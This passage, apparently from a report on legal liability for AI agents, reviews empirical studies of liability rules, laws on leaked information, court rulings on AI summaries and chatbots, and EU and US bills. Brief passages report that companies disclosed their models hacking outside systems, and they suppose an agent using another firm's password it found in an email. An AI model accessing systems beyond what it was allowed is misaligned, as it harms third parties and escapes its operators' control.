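Companies can set up subsidiaries to hold their risks, an option that students in laboratory experiments lack. Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, compared releases of toxic chemicals across American states, some of which had made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up hazardous waste. In the strict states, spills were more closely linked to small firms, as one would expect if larger companies left risky work to firms with little to lose. Angelova and colleagues cite the paper as evidence of how firms escape strict liability. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, found that small companies grew in number in industries that exposed workers to dangers whose effects took years to appear.

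Comparisons between states can mislead because states choose their own laws. A state may adopt strict liability because it has many spills, which would make the rule look worse than it is. Alberini and Austin recognized this problem and wrote a separate paper on why states adopted such laws.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas rule that came closer to isolating the effect of being able to pay. Oil and gas producers must plug their wells and clean up when they finish, but a small producer could avoid this cost by going bankrupt. In the early 2000s, Texas began requiring producers to buy a bond, a form of insurance that covers part of the cost if the producer fails to pay. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially, and their output fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records, and the rest had cost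 society more than it was worth.

This last finding is the best evidence in this section for the theory's prediction about activity. The bond made small producers bear more of the harm from their wells, and they stopped running the wells that were no longer worth it, just as the hospital would return its $3 referrals to the clerks. None of the laboratory experiments tested how much people use a risky technology under each liability rule, which Angelova and colleagues suggest as a subject for future work. But the Texas rule changed who could escape paying and left the liability standard the same, so it does not show that strict liability would do better than negligence.

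### Drivers and their insurers

*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) covers the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states adopted compulsory insurance. Some also adopted no-fault laws, under which people injured in a crash claim from their own insurer and give up part of their right to sue the other driver. The no-fault laws led to about 6% more traffic deaths. Deaths also rose as compulsory insurance led more drivers to get insured, which suggests that insured drivers took less care.

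Neither American no-fault laws nor strict liability requires proof of carelessness, but the no-fault laws reduced how much of the harm drivers had to pay for, while strict liability increases it. The 6% is therefore evidence that liability saves lives, not an argument against strict rules.

Insurance had opposite results in Texas and on the roads, which fits Shavell's point that compulsory cover works well only if the insurer can judge the risk. A company that issues bonds can check a producer's finances and record, and can usually make the producer repay any claims it covers. A car insurer can check a driver's past accidents but can't see whether the driver is looking at a phone.

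### Implants and vaccines

Liability can also discourage products that people need. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines American lawsuits over jaw implants around 1990. The implants' maker went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer used in them. Suppliers of such materials then faced a large legal risk on sales that earned them little, and some stopped selling to implant makers. Patenting of new implants fell sharply compared with other medical technologies, but patenting of polymers did not change significantly, since the suppliers had many other customers. Congress limited the suppliers' liability in 1998.

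*Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), an earlier paper by the same economists, found the reverse. When states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, patenting of medical devices fell, especially in fields where malpractice claims were most common. A doctor who might be sued will pay for a device that makes treatment safer, so liability had created demand for these devices. Together, the two studies suggest that liability encourages innovation when it falls on a party that can buy or build something safer, and discourages it when it falls on a supplier that would lose little by leaving the market.

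Vaccines are a well-known example of a useful product threatened by lawsuits. The US Supreme Court recounts the history in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Claimants filed nine product-liability suits against makers of the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales.

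In 1986 Congress created a compensation scheme for vaccine injuries, funded by a tax on each dose. Injured people must apply to it before they can sue, and do not have to show that the manufacturer did anything wrong. The manufacturer is not liable for side effects that were unavoidable in a properly made vaccine with proper warnings. This resembles Herbosch's suggestion that society share the residual loss when a product has large external benefits.

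The vaccine case is weaker evidence against strict liability than it first seems. Claimants relied on several legal theories, including negligence, and there is no similar country or product to show what would have happened without the lawsuits. Many claimants blamed the whooping cough component for brain damage that later research did not trace to it. Making a company pay for harm it did not cause will discourage its product under either negligence or strict liability. The history does show that companies can leave a market quickly when possible damages far exceed revenue.

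### Leaked data

For information harms, the best-studied laws require companies to tell people about a breach, which is different from making them pay for it. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used complaints from 2002 to 2009 to the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency. States adopted the laws at different times, so the study could compare states that had one with states that did not yet. The laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

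That reduction may have come from companies protecting data better to avoid the embarrassment and cost of sending notices, from people who received notices protecting themselves, for instance by watching their accounts, or both. Only the first resembles the effect of liability. The data count complaints, not thefts, and a notice may prompt someone to report a theft they would otherwise have ignored, in which case the true reduction would be larger.

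Kesari (2023), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, used identity theft complaints from 2000 onwards and separated the laws by what they required. Neither a basic duty to notify customers nor a right for customers to sue had much effect. Requiring companies to notify state regulators as well reduced identity theft reports by about 10%, while requiring them to report even low-risk breaches increased identity theft reports by about 4%. The weak effect of the right to sue is discouraging for any liability rule, strict or not, but it may reflect how hard it is to prove which breach led to a particular theft.

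### What carries over to AI agents

The finding most likely to hold for AI agents is that either kind of liability produces more care than no liability. Small harms are less of an obstacle to this than the laboratory results suggest. A student in Jena gained about three cents from the right decision and may not have thought it worth the effort. A developer makes the decision once and applies it to every document, so across ten million documents the same three cents would be worth €300,000. Large software companies should therefore behave more like the calculating injurer in the theory than students do.

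The more hopeful laboratory results may not carry over to AI agents. Participants held back from harming others even when enforcement was weak, and some took care even when they would owe no damages. But they made a fresh choice each time, and the person they might hurt was usually in the same room. An agent that sends patient records won't stop to reconsider before each one unless someone builds in that check, and the staff who decide whether to build it will never meet the patients.

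This matters most when leaks are hard to trace. A purely self-interested hospital under strict liability will install the filter only if patients can trace more than one leak in four to the hospital. The same threshold applies to a company that can pay only part of each loss. Deffains and colleagues did not test enforcement weaker than one in two. Kesari's result for regulators suggests that a duty to report leaks may be more effective in these cases than a right to sue, although it comes from breaches that companies had already discovered.

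The evidence about small companies applies well to sellers of AI agents and may understate the problem. A toxic waste business needs a site and equipment, and an oil producer in Texas cannot move its wells out of the state. A company that sells an agent built on someone else's model needs no such site, equipment or wells, so it can start with few assets and close after a large claim. A bond like the one in Texas would be harder to design for this company. Texas knows where the wells are and roughly what it costs to plug one, but nobody can predict how many records an agent will leak or what each leak will cost.

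The implant lawsuits are relevant to model developers that supply many kinds of deployers. If a hospital's referrals brought such a developer little revenue but a risk of large claims, the developer might stop serving hospitals and lose almost nothing, as the polymer suppliers did. The comparison is weaker when the developer sells the finished agent, because withdrawing would end its main business. The vaccine case applies least to an agent like the hospital's, since the hospital pays for most of the benefit it receives. It applies more to agents that benefit many people who pay nothing, such as one that finds security flaws in widely used software.

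## Laws on leaked information and the intent they require

An agent that sends a file to the wrong recipient may cost its deployer nothing or several hundred thousand dollars, depending on what the file contains. Suppose an engineering company's agent confuses two customers with similar names and emails a file to the wrong one, who is abroad. If the file contains drawings of a controlled aircraft part, the US government can fine the company even if nobody there knew about the mistake. If it contains Californians' names and Social Security numbers, those people can collect damages only if the company's security was unreasonable. If the agent accesses another company's server without permission, US hacking law applies only if somebody intended the access.

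The table gives the main rules as of 2026. The amounts for exports, sanctions and health records are the original statutory figures, which agencies raise for inflation.

| Law | Required mental state | Who is liable | Remedy | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | None for civil fines; willfulness for crimes | The exporter and anyone who causes or aids the export | Up to $300,000 per violation or twice the transaction's value; loss of export privileges | A license or exception |
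| US sanctions | None for most civil fines | Whoever deals with the sanctioned party | Up to $250,000 or twice the transaction's value | A license; exemption for existing publications |
| US copyright, direct infringement | None | Whoever makes or distributes the copy | Actual loss and profits, or $750 to $30,000 per work | Fair use; permission |
| US short-swing profit rule | None | Directors, officers and owners of more than 10% | The profit goes to the company | Narrow exemptions |
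| US insider trading | Intent or recklessness | Insiders, people who tip others, and people who trade on tips | Return of profits, fines of up to three times the profit, prison | No knowledge of the information; a plan made earlier |
| US health privacy (HIPAA) | None in the lowest tier | Health providers, insurers and their contractors | $100 to $50,000 or more per violation | Correction within 30 days, unless the neglect was willful |
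| EU data protection (GDPR, Article 82) | Fault, which courts presume | Whoever controls or processes the data | Compensation, including for distress | Proof of not being responsible |
| California data breaches | Lack of reasonable security | The business that held the data | $107 to $799 per person, or actual loss if higher | Reasonable security; encryption |
| US defamation | Negligence; for public figures, knowledge or recklessness | The publisher | Damages | Truth; opinion |
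| German orders to stop false statements | None | Whoever makes or adopts the statement | Court order, with fines of up to €250,000 per breach | Truth; lawful opinion |
| US hacking law | Intentional access | Whoever gains access | Damages, usually for losses of at least $5,000; prison | Authorization |

### Fines without fault

The leading export case is *Iran Air v. Kugelman*, decided in 1993 by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In 1985 the airline bought three American-made signal generators in Germany and flew them to Iran without the US license it needed. Its invoice did not mention any restriction. An administrative judge thought the mistake deserved a warning at most, but the Commerce Department imposed the maximum fine of $100,000. The court agreed that the department could punish an unwitting violation, and sent the case back only because the department had not justified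 the amount.

In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), the D.C. Circuit rejected FedEx's argument that nobody can aid a violation without knowing about it. FedEx had paid $500,000 to settle charges that it helped send aircraft parts to prohibited recipients in France and Pakistan. According to the department, FedEx's screening software flagged recipients only if their full names exactly matched the official list, even when their addresses were almost identical to listed ones. The court's review was narrow, because Congress had left it power to correct only blatant errors by the department. The department considers culpability when it sets the fine, and often responds to an isolated careless mistake with a warning letter.

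Other statutes make it harder to hold a company liable for helping someone else break the law. The D.C. Circuit (2024) set aside a $1 million fine on Amazon, whose warehouses had handled unlawful imports of plant and animal products, because civil liability for aiding a violation generally requires conscious participation. A company that only hosts other people's agents therefore faces more legal risk from export controls than from most federal rules.

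Export controls also cover information. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Penalties Issued for Export Violations* describes a fine of nearly $375,000 on a company that uploaded controlled specifications to a Chinese manufacturer's portal. The company also misled the US Navy about who had made the goods, so it was not an innocent offender. KPMG (2026) reports that the government suspended the entire $1.7 million penalty on a brush manufacturer that had no compliance programme and said it did not know it needed a licence. The government will waive the penalty if the company commits no further violations during a year's probation.

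Giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, according to JD Supra. An AI office assistant that answers a foreign colleague's engineering question could therefore make an illegal export.

It is less clear who the exporter would be. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* cites a 2009 government opinion that a cloud provider is not the exporter when a customer uses its computers to create data and send it abroad. However, a model, unlike a rented computer, may write the controlled information itself. Just Security argues that the controls apply to AI outputs, and that the responsible agencies have yet to issue authoritative guidance.

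Sanctions law works in much the same way, but most of it concerns payments and services. Congress exempted existing publications, so an agent could usually forward a published report to a sanctioned customer. Under the Iran rules, the exemption does not cover works that were incomplete at the time of the transaction, so writing a new report for that customer could be a violation. Knowledge does matter under some sanctions rules. Steptoe notes that shipping goods to a third country violates the Iran rules only if the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that they would go on to Iran.

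The US sanctions office, OFAC, also gives companies a reason to report their own mistakes. Its *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* set the starting penalty for an ordinary violation worth $900 at $1,000. If the company reports the violation before the government finds out, the starting penalty is half the transaction's value, or $450.

Copyright infringement needs no intent either, as the Supreme Court held in 1931 in *Buck v. Jewell-LaSalle Realty*. Intent affects only the damages. A court can reduce the minimum award from $750 to $200 per work if the infringer had no reason to suspect infringement, and raise the maximum from $30,000 to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The hard question for agents is who made the copy. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings*, a federal appeals court decided in 2008 that a cable company did not directly copy the programs its customers recorded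 on its servers, because the customers had given the command to record. On that reasoning, a user who tells an agent to attach a particular market report has copied it. The reasoning doesn't settle who made the copy if the agent finds and attaches the report on its own, because no person gave the command to copy it.

The short-swing profit rule, section 16(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, imposes strict liability. Directors, officers and large shareholders must give their company any profit from buying and selling its shares within six months, "irrespective of any intention". If a director's investment agent sells 1,000 shares at $50 in March and buys 1,000 at $40 in June, the director owes the company $10,000, even if neither had any information that other investors lacked.

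Ordinary insider-trading law targets the same abuse as section 16(b) but requires intent or recklessness. Congress was able to make section 16(b) stricter because the rule covers a small group of people who know they are covered, and it takes only their profit.

### Health records and personal data

Under HIPAA, the US health-privacy statute, regulators can fine a hospital for a violation it did not know about and could not have discovered with reasonable diligence. The hospital can avoid the fine by correcting the problem within 30 days of when it knew, or should have known, about it. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, so a patient who lost a job because of a leak would have to rely on state law.

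The regulator must also show that the hospital disclosed the record. In 2021 a federal appeals court threw out a $4.3 million penalty against the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center, which had lost unencrypted devices holding patient data. The judges read "disclosure" as an act by the hospital, which excluded passive losses such as theft. That reading would not help the hospital in the case of the referral agent, because the agent sent the record.

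The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people claim compensation for financial loss and distress. In *Krankenversicherung Nordrhein*, decided in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that liability depends on fault but that courts must presume it, so the organization must prove it was not responsible. In 2024, in *juris*, the court added that a company cannot escape liability just by showing that someone under its authority ignored instructions. A hospital probably could not escape liability by blaming its software either.

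Two of the court's cases closely resemble the misdirected referral. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), shop staff gave a customer's credit documents to another customer and got them back within half an hour. The court held that the mistake alone did not prove that the shop's safeguards were inadequate, and that a hypothetical risk of misuse was not damage if nobody had read the papers. In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), a bank employee sent a message about a job applicant's salary to the wrong person, who knew the applicant. The court held that the applicant's fear or annoyance could count as damage if he proved it. The hospital's patient would have a good claim, since the receptionist read the record and talked about it.

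A California law lets people whose unencrypted data leaks collect a fixed sum without proving loss, but only if the business was negligent, meaning it failed to maintain reasonable security. The law does not cover most patient records, for which another California statute provides $1,000 per patient after a negligent release.

### False statements in Google's AI summaries

In January 2026, someone searched Google for a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam", which the search box had suggested. The AI summary above the results answered yes and described subscription traps and frequent changes of company name. The summary had mixed up the publisher with unrelated businesses, and the law firm's article it cited did not mention the publisher. The publisher complained in February. Google referred the publisher to an online form and then, three weeks after the first complaint,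 asked for more information.

On 28 May, the Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making most of these statements. German law requires anyone who unlawfully interferes with another's rights to stop, even if they are not at fault. Search engines had an exception that required them to act only after someone told them of an obvious violation, because the internet would be unusable without them and they cannot check every page they link to. The court refused to extend this exception to AI summaries because Google's summary made claims that no linked page contained, people can navigate the internet without it, and Google could have checked the summary against its sources.

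Google argued that users know they should check AI answers. The judges replied that users' ability to check a false statement does not excuse it, and that the summaries would be much less useful if people had to read every source.

The ruling leaves open whether Google must check a summary before anyone complains, since this publisher had complained. It also awards no compensation, which under German law would generally require intent or negligence. Google plans to appeal, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*, and says the case concerns "specific and narrow errors".

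Four days later, the Berlin Regional Court II (2026) rejected a perfume company's trademark and competition claims over AI-generated content about imitation scents. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that the Berlin judges thought the search company supplied only the technical framework for summaries of other people's websites. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on direct liability and cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, but not the one from Berlin. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court, which could settle the question.

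The security writer Bruce Schneier thinks the Munich ruling could be devastating for Google's search summaries if it stands. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and 5 trillion searches a year. The estimate assumes every search produces a summary, and he accepts that most errors are harmless. He would still welcome a rule that made Google invest until harmful errors were very rare.

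An American claimant would have to prove at least negligence. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT generated text for a journalist stating that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist did not believe it, and in 2025 a Georgia court dismissed the claim, finding neither negligence by OpenAI nor any damage to Walters.

### Hacking and inside information

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who intentionally access a computer without permission or enter parts of it that are off limits to them. Suppose an agent finds another company's password in an old email and uses it to finish a task. The user may have known nothing about the password. If courts presumed that an agent intends the foreseeable results of its actions, as Ayres and Balkin propose, the user or deployer might still be liable. The statute gives the developer extra protection by barring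 civil claims for negligent software design.

Most accidental leaks would also not count as insider trading. If an agent emails merger plans to the wrong person, the company has not committed insider trading, because the Supreme Court requires a tipper to breach a duty for personal benefit. But if the recipient is an investor or analyst, a separate securities rule requires a public company to publish the information promptly, usually within a day, once a senior official learns of the leak.

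### Three ways to design for the law

To satisfy export controls, a designer would have the agent block disclosures according to the recipient's status. The agent has to know whether a file is controlled, where the recipient is, what citizenship they hold, and whether they appear on any official list. FedEx's trouble suggests that the agent should compare addresses as well as names and allow for different spellings. The check also has to be narrow, because US law forbids employers from discriminating by citizenship more than the export rules require.

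Higher penalties make the agent more cautious. In the earlier example, a strictly liable developer had the agent ask when the chance of error exceeded 1 in 9,000 and refuse when it exceeded 1 in 250. If every error brought a fine of $375,000, these thresholds would fall to about 1 in 340,000 and 1 in 9,400. If only one error in ten led to a fine, they would be about 1 in 34,000 and 1 in 940. The regulator's leniency towards careful companies raises the thresholds again, so in practice this strict rule works partly like a negligence rule.

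Under the GDPR, the designer would log who asked for each disclosure and for what purpose, who received it, and which checks the agent ran. Because courts presume fault, a hospital without such a record may be unable to defend itself. The log can also hurt the hospital, since the patient must first prove that the leak came from there and the log could provide that proof. HIPAA's 30-day period for correcting mistakes is another reason to keep a log. A hospital that compared each day's outgoing records with the referral letters could find a mistake in time to correct it, and not looking doesn't help a hospital that ought to have noticed.

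Logs would not encourage every precaution. HIPAA generally requires hospitals to share only the minimum necessary information, but it exempts disclosures to a provider for treatment. The hospital could therefore send the heart clinic a full psychiatric history without breaking that rule, even though trimming the record would halve the expected harm from sending it to the wrong address.

The safest design keeps inside information out of a trading agent's reach. Suppose a bank has one agent that helps with mergers and another that trades shares. Under a US securities rule, the bank has a defence if the individual who decided on a trade did not know the inside information and the bank had reasonable procedures to prevent its misuse. The rule was written for human traders, so it is uncertain how it applies to an agent's decision. But the bank could defend its trades much more easily if the trading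 agent cannot open the merger files than if it has only been told to ignore them.

A barrier of this kind does not help an agent comply with the short-swing rule, which applies regardless of what the trader knows. For that rule, the designer needs only a date check that stops a director's agent from buying within six months of a sale or selling within six months of a purchase.

### Whether information harms suit strict liability

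Under Shavell's theory, strict liability suits medical records because patients can do nothing to prevent a leak. Copyright owners have more control, since they can choose who receives copies. The Munich publisher could not prevent the first false summary, but it found the error and complained within two weeks.

Leaks are the harms that victims can least prevent, and they are also the hardest to trace. Anyone who sees a false summary can take a screenshot of it, but a patient whose psychiatric history surfaces at work may not know whether it came from the hospital, a pharmacy or an insurer. HIPAA and the GDPR require hospitals to tell patients about serious breaches, but a hospital can do so only if it notices the breach.

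Courts also struggle to value the harm of exposure in money. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The US Supreme Court ruled that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses could sue for damages over those reports. In 2024 Germany's highest civil court held that losing control of one's data is damage in itself, but suggested that about €100 might be enough compensation.

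Fixed sums avoid arguments over what a leak is worth, but they can be far too low or far too high. A strictly liable hospital would install the $2 filter only if it expected to pay more than $2,500 for each leak, so neither €100 nor California's maximum of $799 would be enough. When one theft exposes millions of records, the total becomes enormous. After a thief took a computer holding the records of about four million Sutter Health patients, the claimants sought $1,000 each, or about $4 billion. A California court dismissed the case in 2014 because the claimants had not shown that anyone had looked at the records.

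Negligence has these problems too. In theory, a court could make up for untraced leaks by raising the award. If patients traced one leak in ten, the hospital would have to pay $100,000 for each proven leak that did $10,000 of harm. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled this out under the GDPR, because compensation must not punish. Regulators can impose larger fines, but the court decided in 2023 that fines require intent or negligence.

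The government can impose export fines without proving fault or damage. HIPAA's lowest tier of fines is similar, except that a hospital pays nothing if it corrects the mistake within 30 days. This defence gives hospitals a reason to look for their own mistakes, which an ordinary strict liability rule does not always do. But these fines do not compensate the patient.

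## Laws, rulings and bills on harm by AI agents

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States makes a developer pay for every harm its AI agent causes. A new EU product liability law comes closest, since a claimant must prove a defect but not carelessness. American courts mostly apply negligence. Politicians of both parties talk about making AI companies pay, and members of Congress have proposed several changes to the law. How strict each proposal is depends on what the injured person would have to prove.

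### Software as a product in the European Union

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces one from 1985 and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), it will likely make compensation easier to get for harm from defective AI software. A directive binds member states rather than companies, so each state had until the same date to write it into national law. If a country is late, claimants there cannot rely on the directive itself against a private developer, but judges must interpret the old national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

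Article 4 lists software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's computer or the developer's servers. American courts still disagree about whether software is a product. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the whole product, so a claim over the referral agent could be brought against both the company that sold it and the company that trained the model inside it. A hospital that only runs the agent is not liable under the directive unless it substantially modifies the software.

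A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, and under the preamble, a manufacturer is responsible if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior. Unlike in most American courts, the claimant does not have to propose a safer design. But harm alone does not prove a defect. If courts decided that nobody can expect an agent to get every address right, an agent that misdirects one record in 5,000 might not be defective.

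The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Article 10 has the court presume a defect if the developer withholds relevant evidence, if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

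The duty to disclose covers only the evidence a developer has, so a developer that kept no logs has none to disclose. Claimants would still have a lower standard of proof for complex products, and the developer would find their claims harder to rebut without logs. This reduces the incentive to keep poor records, but does not remove it.

A careful developer's main protection is the development-risk defense in Article 11. A developer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the developer controlled the product. The developer's own ignorance is no defense, so a developer gains nothing by avoiding tests. A developer that updates its agent online still controls it after the sale, so it has to keep up with new research.

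The defense probably does not cover errors that everyone expects but nobody can predict one by one. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court considered blood that had infected patients with hepatitis C. Doctors knew that some bags carried the virus but had no test to find them. The judge rejected the defense, which came from the 1985 directive, because the risk was known. An agent with a known error rate of one in 5,000 seems similar. A developer would have a better argument if its agent did something that no researcher had seen a model do. Some countries, such as Finland and Luxembourg, did not allow the defense under the old directive, and the new one lets them continue to exclude it.

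The directive does little about leaks. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally. Its preamble excludes claims based only on a financial loss or an invasion of privacy. A developer might therefore have to pay if its agent deleted someone's family photos, but not if the agent sent them to a stranger, unless the exposure made the owner ill. The patient who lost a job because of a misdirected record would have to sue under the EU's data protection law, which requires fault but presumes it.

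The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume that a defendant's proven fault had caused an AI system's harmful output, and let them order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Outside the areas that EU law covers, someone harmed by a carelessly run agent therefore depends on their own country's ordinary liability rules.

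### California's AB 316 and the first rulings

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to Humanoid Liability's online summary, *AI Legislation*, defendants can still argue that they took ordinary care, that the AI did not cause the injury, that the harm was not foreseeable, or that the claimant was partly at fault.

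Under AB 316, the hospital could not defend itself by saying that the agent chose the wrong clinic on its own. It could still argue that it had installed the filter and that no reasonable hospital would have done more. The law therefore leaves negligence in place, and the patient still bears any loss that reasonable care would not have prevented. A developer might also make much the same excuse by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. This argument should usually fail for a misdirected record, because courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the exact way it happened was. It might succeed when an agent did something entirely new.

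A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar excuse in 2024 without any special statute. *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* recounts how Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline refused to pay and called the chatbot a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own words. The tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which is based on a lack of reasonable care. The airline had offered no information about how the chatbot worked, and when a company cannot or will not explain its precautions, negligence gives much the same result as strict liability.

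The most prominent American ruling on AI as a product came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of a chatbot app after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, a heavy user of the app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claim go ahead. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the decision as a sign that courts are starting to treat AI systems as products. The judge treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app, not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

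The distinction between an app and its expressions should matter less for agents than for chatbots. If an agent sends a medical record to the wrong person, for example, the patient's claim concerns the agent's action rather than any idea it expressed. Even if American courts treat an agent as a product, most would still apply the alternative-design test, which is close to negligence.

### The White House and Congress

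The Trump administration wants to rely on liability instead of safety rules for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). According to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. On 9 October the administration's AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but did not specify the consequences for those that don't.

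Existing American law mostly does not provide the strict liability that Bessent's remark seems to describe. Lawyers told Eastland that few precedents settle who pays for the acts of a rogue agent or how careful its developer has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it is also unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they tell a model to do. Relying on existing law leaves these questions to judges, who can decide them only after somebody has been hurt and has sued.

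The administration also had AI executives sign safety commitments on 29 September, which Trump called "morally binding". Nobody can sue a company merely for breaking a moral promise. But the document describes "layers of controls and audits" that companies should have, and a claimant in a negligence case could offer it as evidence of what a reasonable developer does.

The main federal hacking statute requires intent, so it fits poorly when an AI agent breaks into a computer unprompted. Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". After OpenAI and other companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act. Hawley announced the bill on 29 September, according to Roll Call's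 *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Two days later, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced it.

The bill would amend the hacking statute and set different tests for operators and developers, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

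Hawley described the aim as punishing reckless design, but the bill applies an ordinary negligence test, which considers what a developer should have known and what safeguards were reasonable. Operators' liability would continue to depend on what they knew. The change would still be large, because the statute currently bars civil claims for negligent software design. A developer would have a reason to limit its agent's use of passwords the agent came across, and to keep records showing that it had done so. The bill would not help the hospital's patient, since sending a record to the wrong address is not hacking.

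### The AI LEAD Act

Hawley has also sponsored a broader bill with the Democratic senator Dick Durbin. His office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025) compares AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can then sue the maker. Under the bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, claimants could win against a developer by proving a lack of reasonable care in the design, a lack of reasonable care in the instructions or warnings, a broken express promise about the product, or a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" that caused the harm.

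The bill's claim over design closely follows current American law. The claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Only the claim over a dangerous defect is strict, since the developer is liable even if it "exercised all possible care". The bill does not explain what makes a product defective under the strict claim. That claim's wording comes from the American Law Institute's older Restatement, which judged a product by what ordinary consumers expect. If courts used that test, a claimant could win without pointing to a safer design, and the bill would be about as strict as the EU directive. If they applied the alternative-design test instead, the strict claim would add little.

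In other respects the bill goes further than the directive. It counts financial and reputational injury as harm, so the patient could claim for the lost job. It also treats unexpected behavior as part of a product's design, which makes it harder for a developer to argue that it never designed the agent to confuse two clinics.

The bill directs most claims at the developer. A deployer is liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. Otherwise a court must dismiss the deployer, as long as the developer is part of the case and can pay. If the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach, the court can hold the deployer liable in its place, and the deployer can then try to recover the money from the developer.

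That substitution solves part of the judgment-proof problem. In an earlier example, a developer that could pay only $1,000 of each $10,000 loss added 20 cents a task to its price for liability, so its leaky agent was the cheapest on the market. If the leaks counted as defects under the bill, the hospital would have to cover the other $9,000, or $1.80 a task. It would then bear the full $2 cost of the leaks and have a reason to buy a safer agent or one from a solvent developer. But the hospital would need to know how often the agent leaked, and few buyers can find that out.

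Developers could not use contracts with deployers, or terms of service, to waive rights or limit liability unreasonably. States could keep stronger protections.

### Drafts that go further, and one that does not

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October 2026. According to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, which makes it the strictest of the federal proposals. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the bill is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue developers. This fits the economic theory, because third parties cannot bargain for a safer agent.

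A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would place a duty of care on developers, which her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes as a duty to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users. This is a negligence standard, and it may be narrower than existing negligence law, because a patient whose record a hospital's agent sends to the wrong place is not one of the agent's users.

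The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

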